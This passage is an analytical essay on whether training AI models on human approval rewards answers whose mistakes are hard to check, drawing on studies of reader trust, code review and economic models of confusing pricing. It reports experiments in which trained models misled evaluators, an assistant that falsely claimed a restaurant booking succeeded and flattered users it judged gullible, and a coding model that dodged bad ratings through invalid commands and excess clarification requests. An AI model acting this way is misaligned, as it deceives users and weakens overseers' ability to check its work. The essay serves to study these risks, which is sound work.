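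The adviser also earns more from bad accounts, whereas evaluators approve an assistant's correct answers more often than its wrong ones in either style. Training on approval therefore rewards correctness too, but less so in the dense style, where each additional percentage point of correct answers adds only 0.30 points of approval, compared with 0.65 in the plain style. A model that already writes densely would gain less than half as much approval from correcting its mistakes. When a question is too hard for the model to answer correctly, changing its style may be the only way to get more approval.

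Sellers can plan ahead, as the memory-chip shops on Pricewatch did, but RLHF can reinforce only what the model writes. If a way of hiding mistakes never appears in the sampled answers, it can't be rewarded, however well it would have worked. A capable model might gain some of the sellers' foresight by reasoning about what its evaluators will notice, but the formula doesn't require such reasoning.

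Unlike a shopper comparing rival firms, an annotator often compares two answers from the same model, which may share a mistake. Suppose one answer states the mistake plainly and the other states it densely. An evaluator who judges each answer separately, and picks at random when they seem equally good, will choose the dense one 65% of the time if he doesn't mind its length. A reward model fitted to such choices would score the dense answer about 0.6 points higher.

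Comparing two answers can also expose the mistake. An evaluator who notices it in the plain answer can look for it in the dense one, and then the dense answer has no advantage. This can't happen with thumbs-up ratings, where the evaluator sees only one answer. Comparison also helps less as training goes on, because once most of the model's answers are dense, few pairs include a plain one.

### What the training process changes

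Bank customers can learn to distrust complicated fee schedules, but a reward model keeps applying the pattern it learned from evaluators' past choices until the developer collects new ones. It also applies that pattern to answers nobody has rated. If evaluators approved dense answers about tax because they missed the mistakes in them, the reward model may learn to score dense answers highly in general, even on questions where people would have preferred a plain answer.

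Reward models can also favour features that people don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models' preferences with human judgements of answers altered to contain more jargon, vagueness and other features. The mismatch was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for structure, such as lists. Reward models preferred jargon and vague statements more often than people did. Language models acting as evaluators also tended to favour vague answers. An assistant could therefore learn to write vaguely even if no human evaluator had been fooled.

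A reward model can also credit density for approval that comes from correctness. Suppose a model tends to write densely about topics it handles well, so that 95% of its dense answers are correct and 80% of its plain ones are. With the approval rates used above, its dense answers get 83.5% approval and its plain answers get 82%. The dense answers would get almost 92% if they were written plainly. But a reward model trained only on the answers as written could easily learn to favor density.

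*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how training on approval can increase agreement with users. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), RLHF strengthens a model's tendency to endorse the user's view when such endorsements already go with high reward among the starting model's answers. The reward model then gives high reward for the agreement itself. The same condition should apply to density, but the evidence about agreement is incomplete. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes it as mostly observational, and it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both cause the increase.

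*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* also argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a preference for one answer doesn't show whether that answer is better or just more agreeable. That seems too strong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that in three collections of human preferences, the preferred answers agreed with users only somewhat more on average than the rejected ones. Ties were common, and the largest margins were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. The reward for agreement varied with the subject, whether the user's claim was valid, and how the ratings were collected. If density works similarly, evaluators might reward it on tax questions and penalize it elsewhere, and better ratings could help.

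Developers usually also penalize a model for drifting away from its starting point. If the penalty has weight β, the model with the highest total score gives each answer a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose the starting model writes 20% of its answers densely, can tell right answers from wrong ones, and receives the expected approval as its reward. With β at 0.1, it will end up writing 75% of its wrong answers and 8% of its correct ones densely. With β at 0.5, it will write 29% of its wrong answers and 17% of its correct ones densely. A strong penalty therefore keeps the model close to its old habits, including any habit of writing obscurely.

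The penalty also keeps rare tricks rare at first. If the starting model buried one wrong answer in a thousand, a round of training with β at 0.1 would raise that to only about 1.2%. But if the developer then used the trained model as the starting model for another round, the share would rise to 13%, and a third round done in the same way would raise it to 64%. These figures assume that evaluators' approval rates stay the same and that nobody notices the change in style.

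## Do people approve AI answers they cannot check?

In the invented example, evaluators approved 30% of wrong answers written plainly and 60% of those written densely. Experiments with real readers suggest that on hard questions, a short, clear explanation is usually enough to get a wrong answer approved.

### How many wrong answers get through

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Before answering each question, they saw an answer from an AI assistant that was wrong half the time.

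*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports a similar test that used exam questions, with explanations written by two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. The models got about half of these questions right, and participants accepted their answers 82% of the time. When participants overruled a model, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%.

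Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people to judge claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Some participants saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, and others saw passages from Wikipedia. Both groups judged about 74% of claims correctly, compared with 59% for people who had no help. Participants took a minute to use the explanations and two and a half minutes to use the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

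| Experiment | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, explained answers without sources | 83% | 78% |
| Steyvers and colleagues (calculated from the figures above) | 78% | 86% |
| Si and colleagues | 65% | 87% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers chose hard questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so many participants probably leaned towards the wrong answer anyway. Participants accepted 78% of Theta's wrong answers even without an explanation. Similarly, people with no help misjudged 51% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, and its explanations raised that rate by 14 percentage points.

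If users approve 78% of plainly written wrong answers, dense writing can raise that rate by at most 22 percentage points. Obfuscation therefore adds little approval from readers who can't check even a clear answer. It adds the most from readers who would have caught the mistake in a plain version, such as the bank customer who knows that she overdraws twice a month. Readers can catch many mistakes when they have the evidence in front of them. In a small test in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), people looking at a picture caught 70% of the mistakes in an ordinary model's descriptions of it.

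### What raises approval and what hides mistakes

Some features of an answer, such as an explanation, make people like it more without making its mistakes harder to find. Kim and colleagues' participants rated how well Theta had justified its answers on a seven-point scale. They gave wrong answers 2.8 without an explanation and 5.5 with one, the same rating they gave correct answers with explanations. A reward model fitted to these ratings would learn to favor answers with explanations, but would learn almost nothing about correctness.

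People also tend to be more confident in an AI's answer when its explanation is longer. Steyvers and colleagues had models write each explanation at three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in about 9 words, while the longest were typically 64 to 115 words. Participants gave higher estimates of the probability that an answer was right when the explanation was longer, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have been more confident in the right one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference that may be noise. Guessing would give 50%.

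By the same measure, the models' internal confidence picked out the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, compared with about 60% for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. So a model's internal confidence may well identify doubtful answers that its readers can't, and the model would need that information to write only those answers densely. It could also use the information to warn readers. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where phrases like "I am not sure" matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

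A model's tone can be a poor guide to how certain it is. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) compared how assertive a model's answers sounded with how certain the model was internally, and found a correlation of 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Assertive wording raises approval and hides mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told five models to write in different styles, then had one group of crowdworkers rate the answers' overall quality and another mark their errors. The researchers told the second group to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and also checked a sample themselves.

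| Style the models were told to use | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in those as in the cautious ones. In this experiment, complex wording didn't clearly make errors harder for crowdworkers to detect. They marked errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in the simple answers and about a quarter as often in the complex ones. But answers that people saw as more complex tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.53, so complexity may have raised approval.

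The researchers checked at most about 60 answers in each style, so a few errors could change these percentages considerably. The complex style also used long words and technical terms. Hosking and colleagues did not test hidden omissions like the one in the bank example.

Other evidence on whether fuller explanations make people overconfident is mixed. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), people's average confidence in their wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90 when they read the fullest AI-written narratives, though their confidence also tracked their accuracy somewhat better. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no substantial effect of explanation type on how well confidence matched accuracy.

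### Contradictions and sources

An explanation can also reveal a mistake. Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of its twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions like this, and participants accepted them 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. Three questions are too few to be sure that the contradictions caused the difference. But if they did, users would be more likely to approve a wrong explanation if it left out the figures they could compare, much as the buried bank answer left out the $70.

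Links to sources should make an answer easier to check. Kim and colleagues found that when links were added to answers that included an explanation, people accepted fewer of the wrong answers (76.9%, down from 82.8%) and slightly more of the correct ones (79.9%, up from 78.2%).

Whether training would reward the links depends on what counts as approval. If evaluators approve the answers they accept, by these figures adding links gains approvals only when more than about 78% of answers are correct. Below that, the assistant loses more from exposed mistakes than it gains in credibility. If evaluators instead approve answers according to how well justified they seem, adding links increases approval when as few as 13% of answers are correct, because the links raised that rating by 0.47 points for correct answers and lowered it by only 0.07 for wrong ones. Both thresholds are rough because they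 rest on small differences, but approving answers that look well sourced could clearly reward different behaviour from approving answers users believe.

### Do people open the sources?

People rarely click on the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI Overview, a summary written by AI above the search results, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Many may have wanted a quick fact and found it, so not clicking doesn't always mean that someone trusted a doubtful claim.

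People often don't open sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students that task with nine assistants. With every assistant, the students opened references no more than about 12% of the time, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

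Readers who opened a link still accepted 63% of Theta's wrong answers, compared with 76% for readers who had links but opened none. The linked sources were real and mostly accurate. Readers chose whether to click, so opening a link may not explain the whole difference.

People may check more when somebody is watching. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT. They clicked on sources 64% of the time, compared with about 26% in the online experiment. A developer who watches a few careful testers could therefore overestimate how much ordinary users check.

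### Programmers reviewing AI-written code

Programmers should be better at checking AI answers than people answering trivia questions, because they know the subject, can run the code, and often have to maintain it afterwards. Another programmer also usually reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the program.

Reviewers report being wary of AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 65% said they start with less trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. If they were still unsure about a change after reviewing it, 44% said they would block it if it was AI-written, and 19% if it was human-written. According to the models of advisers and certifiers, work that is hard to check should put off wary reviewers like these.

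But in the experiment closest to this question, developers accepted incorrect code revisions more often when the code was more complex. Rahman and colleagues describe the study, in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to decide whether to accept a revision. Labelling the revision as written by AI or by a person had no statistically supported effect, which suggests that the wariness people report in surveys may not always affect what they do. It is unclear how complexity affected acceptance of correct revisions. If developers rejected more of those, an assistant might gain nothing overall from writing complicated code.

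Reviewers also care about who is accountable for a code change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on a reviewer when AI-written code arrives without a rationale, evidence of testing, or anyone taking responsibility for it. The study's respondents did not reject code just because AI had written it.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review. When they compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects, 29% of the AI-written ones and 35% of the human-written ones went unreviewed. People took part in 42% of the reviews of AI-written pull requests and 47% of the reviews of human-written ones. The difference was larger for reviews done entirely by people, which covered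 8% of the reviewed AI-written pull requests and 25% of the reviewed human-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent.

Reviewers can also become less thorough as the volume of code grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. An approval without comment is weak evidence that somebody checked the code. Yet developers did not undo or repair changes more often than before. The code may have been good enough to need less scrutiny, automated reviewers may have caught the mistakes, or some problems may not have surfaced yet.

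Developers turn down many AI suggestions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they adopted code suggestions from human reviewers at a rate almost 40 percentage points higher than those from AI reviewers. In a sample of the AI suggestions they didn't adopt, the most common reason was that the code was wrong. The AI suggestions they did adopt made programs longer and more complex than the human ones did. This could mean that developers are more likely to accept complicated suggestions, but AI reviewers may also propose bigger changes.

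Less experienced programmers may give up on checking. The software engineering students interviewed for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) said they kept working with AI output they couldn't fully understand, even though they knew it might be wrong. One student who was short of time checked an answer by asking a different model, but the models "kept giving similar answers". Comparing models this way can't expose a mistake that both make.

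### Do readers punish long and difficult answers?

Public rankings of AI models offer evidence on length from very large numbers of votes. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site fits the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, as developers do with reward models, except that each model gets one score for its overall strength. To adjust for length, the ranking adds a term to the formula:

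probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + b × d))

Here s is a model's strength, d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and b is the effect of length on votes. The ranking can separate length from strength because the same model writes the longer answer in some contests and the shorter one in others. Suppose b is 0.25, model A's answers are typically one unit longer than model B's, and A wins 60% of the votes between them. Without the length advantage, A would win about 54%.

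In August 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced a ranking adjustment for the length of answers and their use of headings, lists and bold type. Length mattered far more than the other three. The adjustment changed the rank of some models, lowering GPT-4o mini and raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The adjustment shows that voters tend to prefer the longer of two answers from equally strong models, but not that length fools them. A longer answer may cover more of the question, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality along with the padding. The adjustment also doesn't measure how hard an answer is to check. It would lower the score of the buried bank answer for its four paragraphs, but not for its jargon or the missing $70.

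Hosking and colleagues found that people's quality ratings rose with length only until answers became repetitive. In the comparison described earlier, people liked jargon and vagueness less than reward models did. Reviewers of AI-written code, who may have to maintain it, said they trust a change more when its size is limited. Such dislikes work against obfuscation and are probably strongest among people who will have to use or repair what they approve.

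Evaluators can penalize padding only if they notice it, and complex wording can hide it. When Hosking and colleagues gave the models no instructions about style, crowdworkers marked 3.2% of answers as repetitive and the researchers marked 5.1%. When the researchers told the models to write in a complex style, crowdworkers again marked 3.2%, but the researchers marked 15.2%.

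## Has training made models' errors harder to spot?

In two experiments, people missed a larger share of a model's mistakes after training than before. Researchers trained one model on a stand-in for human approval and the other only on whether its answers were correct, so mistakes can become harder to spot even when a model isn't trained on approval. Training on approval has clearly produced flattery, false claims and persuasive arguments, but there is much less evidence that it makes answers needlessly hard to check.

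### Judges with three minutes, or ten

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested small models on two tasks before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Using the passage and the argument, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether the model they were judging had been through RLHF.

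For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's earlier judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to do the same for the programming task, so they based that reward on a pilot in which people had checked each program with two or three simple tests. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, but it counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, about 34 on average.

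| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the first reward, the judges' error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The judges tried no less hard after training. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes both times, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after training.

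In the reading task, training made the arguments more persuasive. Before training, one argument for a wrong answer started by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and judges found their invented evidence more convincing. One judge who saw made-up statistics about academic publishing wrote that they "indicate that the answer is correct". An invented quotation can fool people who don't search the passage for it, even though the passage is no harder to search. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar point about references. Somebody has to check the references to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and developers who collect preferences usually skip that step because it is expensive.

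The programs come closer to obfuscation. After training, the model's wrong programs had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, which are small pieces of code that each do one job. In one example, both versions of the model wrote a wrong program. The earlier version put the faulty step in a function called "check", where judges could easily find it. The later version used nested loops and conditions that judges struggled to follow, so they relied on their own tests, and the program passed them all. It passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program.

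### What the models were never shown

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code behind this experiment and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The model in training received only about the first tenth of a typical story. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and found that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples did not.

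A model that can't find out the answer can earn more reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both models the full story, which required a newer model that could read longer texts. They also had it reason before answering, and rewrote the instructions for the reward model. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

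Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three cases, the reading task with the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes, and they did not repeat the human study. So we don't know whether people would have found the remaining mistakes more convincing. If judges had approved wrong answers at the same rates as in the original study, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after, they would have approved fewer wrong answers overall after training, about 20 per 100 questions instead of 24, because the model made far fewer mistakes. But each remaining mistake would have been harder to catch.

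The missing text can't fully explain the original result either. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy fell back to roughly chance, but the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The older model or its instructions must also have contributed.

In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published alongside their criticism, Wen and colleagues say they never instructed the models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They add that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have this problem.

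The reply is reasonable for the reward model, since many people do rate answers without opening the source. It is less convincing for the model being trained, because a developer who wants correct answers has good reason to let that model read the text. The reading task therefore shows that training can make a model more persuasive when it can't learn to answer correctly, but provides little evidence about models that can.

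Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object to using this experiment as evidence of how often models act on it in practice. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri co-wrote, argues more generally that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI need stronger evidence before people base safety decisions on them.

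The programming result has held up better, though nobody has rerun the experiment. Chandna and colleagues found that training cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments). The limit may have favoured dense code, because a longer program would be incomplete and probably fail. The researchers would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

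But even if the programming result is right, human approval can't have caused the unreadable code, because the reward came from running each program on two tests and nobody read the program. A clear program and a tangled one earned the same reward if both passed. The tangled code may have been a side effect of the length limit, or of adding special cases to pass the simple tests. Confusing a reader earned no reward, though it might have if Wen and colleagues had gone on to train the model on the ten students' approvals.

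### If training removes the easy mistakes first

A model's mistakes can also become harder to spot, on average, because training removes mostly the obvious ones. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, 60 of them easy to spot and 40 hard. People catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 66 in total. Training then corrects 40 of the easy mistakes and 10 of the hard ones. Of the 50 that remain, people catch 27. The detection rate has fallen from 66% to 54%, even though each remaining mistake is as easy to spot as it was before.

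Users are better off in this example, because they now miss 23 mistakes instead of 34. If training had hidden the same 100 mistakes in jargon, they would miss more. A lower detection rate is therefore weak evidence of obfuscation unless we also know how many mistakes people miss in total and whether the same mistake has become harder to find.

This explanation fits much of what Pang and colleagues found with models that answer questions about pictures. They rewarded the models only for correct answers, which they checked against reference answers that people had reviewed. The reward did not depend on an evaluator's approval, so training gave the models no incentive to seek it. Before this training, people caught 70% of the mistakes in one model's picture descriptions. Afterwards they caught 60% and took slightly longer on average to decide.

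Pang and colleagues had already measured how hard different mistakes are to spot. Volunteers had 20 seconds to compare a picture with a statement about it, and five people judged each statement. A mistake counted as obvious if at least four caught it. It counted as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the typical response took more than 12 seconds. For a picture of a boat under a cloudy sky, for example, 80% of people rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden.

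Training on correctness reduced both kinds of mistake, but it reduced the obvious ones more.

| Model | Reduction in errors on obvious items | Reduction in errors on elusive items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49% | 34% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 58% | 36% |

The human study used the model in the last row. If we apply its error rates to all the obvious and elusive items that Pang and colleagues collected, the elusive share of its mistakes rises from 48% to 59%. If people catch obvious mistakes 50 percentage points more often than elusive ones, this shift would lower the detection rate by about 5 points, or half the drop that Pang and colleagues observed.

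The other half might be chance, since the study had only ten participants and 100 sentences per model. The sentences also came from a different task, in which Pang and colleagues asked the models to describe pictures "boldly" and guess at blurry details so that they would make plenty of mistakes. If the detection rates from these descriptions held for the test questions, people would miss about 9 mistakes per 100 questions after training, compared with 12 before.

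Pang and colleagues also trained a version with larger penalties for mistakes on items that people had found hard to judge. People caught 77.2% of its mistakes. Removing easy mistakes can't explain this improvement. By the same calculation, 55% of this version's mistakes would be elusive, more than before any training, so people should have caught fewer than 70%. Either the training also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made in its descriptions, or the small sample was misleading.

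A similar pattern appears in code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested whether language models could recognize wrong programs that had passed a weak set of tests. They did well when a small model had written the programs, but only somewhat better than chance when leading models had. The comparison covers just two leading models and can't separate the effect of training from other differences between large and small models. But the result is what we would expect if more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes.

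Wen and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because they compared false approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increase in false approvals can't have come from the trained model answering the easy questions correctly and leaving only the hard ones. But its mistakes on the same question could still have changed. Before training, for example, the model might write a program that crashes on a simple input and also uses the wrong formula for large numbers. Rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests would tend to remove the crash but leave the wrong formula, and judges who mostly ran simple tests would then approve the program.

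Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness, based on the right answers for the reading task and the full set of tests for the programs. These models became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. So correcting some of a model's mistakes doesn't necessarily make the rest much more convincing. The reading task is weaker evidence for this, because the reward depended only on the chosen answer. Training therefore didn't reward better arguments, and judges often said they were unsure.

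### Simulated users who are easy to win over

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the incentive more directly by training a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. Carroll is also one of the critics of the study by Wen and colleagues.

In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a restaurant table, but the booking system returns an error that only the assistant can see. Simulated users tended to rate the assistant badly when it told them about the error. The assistant learned to say it had made the booking. At other times it asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk the user out of going.

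This resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an agent that hides error messages, except that here a language model learned the behaviour in conversation. Claiming that the booking succeeded is a plain falsehood, which the user could expose by calling the restaurant. Talking the user out of the booking is somewhat closer to obfuscation, because it may involve no false statements, yet the user has to ask directly to learn that the booking failed. The assistant's words are still easy to understand, but it changes the subject so that the failure doesn't come up.

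Williams and colleagues then tried to stop the lying by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task the lies stopped, but the assistant learned to discourage bookings instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. After an error the user couldn't see, the assistant agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first.

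That advice is sensible out of context. The filter had removed easily recognized misconduct, much as training on correctness removes obvious mistakes. But in the booking task, subtler misconduct also became more common, because users' ratings still rewarded hiding the error. Filtering alone would not have caused this increase. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a reward combined with an imperfect check can make a fault harder to detect.

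The model also learned to treat users differently. In conversations that resembled therapy, some simulated users gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to identify them from notes about their character and behaved well with the rest. In one example from Williams and colleagues, a chef had shouted at his co-workers and his wife. The model encouraged him to look for the causes of his stress when he had "independent" traits, but told him that his staff and family were weak and to blame when he had "gullible" traits.

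This is harmful flattery rather than hard-to-understand writing, but the same ability would matter for obfuscation. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, Hilton usually can't tell wary guests from naive ones, but an assistant that remembers its users might be able to tell who checks its answers and write densely only for those who don't. If 2% of users each needed ten more minutes to judge an answer, the average would rise by only 12 seconds, which standard tests could easily miss. The models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than before on tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

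The experiment shows what training can produce when the incentive is present, but not how common the incentive is. Williams and colleagues designed some users to reward bad behaviour, and notes in the assistant's memory made these users easy to recognize. In follow-up experiments with less obvious clues, the model sometimes had slightly more trouble recognizing them. On the other hand, the starting model had already received safety training and behaved well in nearly every setting. Adding more safety training during the experiment had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the data.

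### Vague phrasing in a simulated shop

Liang and colleagues also looked at how their shopping assistant phrased its answers after training for user satisfaction. More than 80% of its answers received the top rating. A language model judged whether each answer contained certain kinds of misleading language, and every kind became more frequent after the training. Empty rhetoric rose by 40%, weasel words by 27%, and unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead) by more than 55%. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the increases were only 8% to 10%.

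Vague language, which would be the best sign of obfuscation here, did little damage. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of phrasing worsened shoppers' decisions. Weasel words did a little harm before training, but afterward neither they nor empty rhetoric had a detectable harmful effect. The harm from paltering (misleading people with true statements) nearly doubled, and unverified claims remained about as harmful as before.

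After training, the assistant was also more likely to say that a product had the feature a shopper wanted when its information didn't mention that feature. It did this in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. Liang and colleagues compared these claims with the model's internal probability that they were true. They conclude that training weakened the model's tendency to report the truth more than it impaired the model's ability to recognize it.

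Most of this is falsehood and persuasion. The increase in vague phrasing probably wasn't a way of avoiding scrutiny, because these shoppers could check only the price. They may have liked enthusiastic answers. Liang and colleagues also didn't measure how long checking an answer took, so their results can't show whether checking became harder.

### Reports from developers

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case in which a company gave users' approval more weight and then regretted it. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Most other tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

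The update is evidence of flattery, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that answers became harder to check. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up ratings. The way the company missed the problem is still relevant, because a test of what users like would favour a confusing version if it got more approval, as with StubHub's ticket pages. Some testers found the flattery odd, but a tester would have to know the right answer to notice a mistake buried in an explanation.

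Programmers show approval differently, by accepting an edit and leaving it in their code. The software company Cursor trained its code-completion model on whether users accepted its suggestions, and later used a similar method to train Composer, a model that edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that collects users' responses, converts them into rewards and can release a new version of the model every five hours. In a comparison on real users, this training made edits 2.3% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1%.

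Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad ratings. One was to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer has to issue commands to carry out a task, for example to open a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so those attempts didn't count against Composer. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as failures.

The other habit, asking the user to clarify the request, was harder to recognize as a fault because it is often the right thing to do. Composer used it to put off risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. It began asking so often that the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop and changed the reward.

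Both habits let Composer avoid being judged, and neither is flattery, persuasion or obfuscation. Avoiding judgement can earn more reward than a dense answer when both wrong and confusing edits risk rejection. The habits show that a model trained on real users' behaviour can quickly find a gap in its reward, and that a developer who tracks the right metric can close it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test. That is plausible for code that fails while the programmer is still working on it, but Composer receives most of its feedback within an hour, and a hidden mistake may take longer to cause trouble. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as models take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit, though a finished result can also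 contain far more code to check.

An edit may stay in a program because it is good, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex, so a reward for lasting edits could favour complicated code. Cursor could check this by measuring whether Composer's edits become harder to read from one version to the next, but Jackson and colleagues report no readability figures.

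## Does competition make sellers and assistants clearer?

A programmer who finds Composer's edits confusing can switch to another company's model. If enough programmers did so, Cursor would have a reason to make the edits clearer, whatever Composer's training reward favoured. But economists' models give conflicting results on competition. In some, each new rival makes firms more confusing, and in others it makes them simpler.

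### Why more banks can mean more confusing fees

*Competition over Agents with Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2005) studies customers who judge a bank by one of its many fees. Each of the bank's services creates a gain of 1, which the bank and the customer share. The customer doesn't know which services she will need, so she checks one at random at each bank and chooses the bank with the best terms among those she saw. She then gets that bank's average terms.

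If customers check only one service before choosing a bank, a bank can profit by being generous on some services and greedy on others. Suppose two rivals each give customers a share of the gain that varies evenly from 0 to 1 across services. If a third bank gives customers half the gain on every service, it beats both rivals a quarter of the time and earns 0.125 per customer in the market. If it instead gives them all the gain on half its services and none on the rest, it wins whenever the customer checks a generous one, which is half the time. It still keeps half the gain on average, so its earnings double to 0.25.

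With two banks, the equilibrium terms are spread evenly. With six, each bank gives the customer the whole gain on about 49% of its services and at most about a tenth of it on each of the others. The customer gets half the gain on average however many banks there are, so more competition only makes the terms more uneven.

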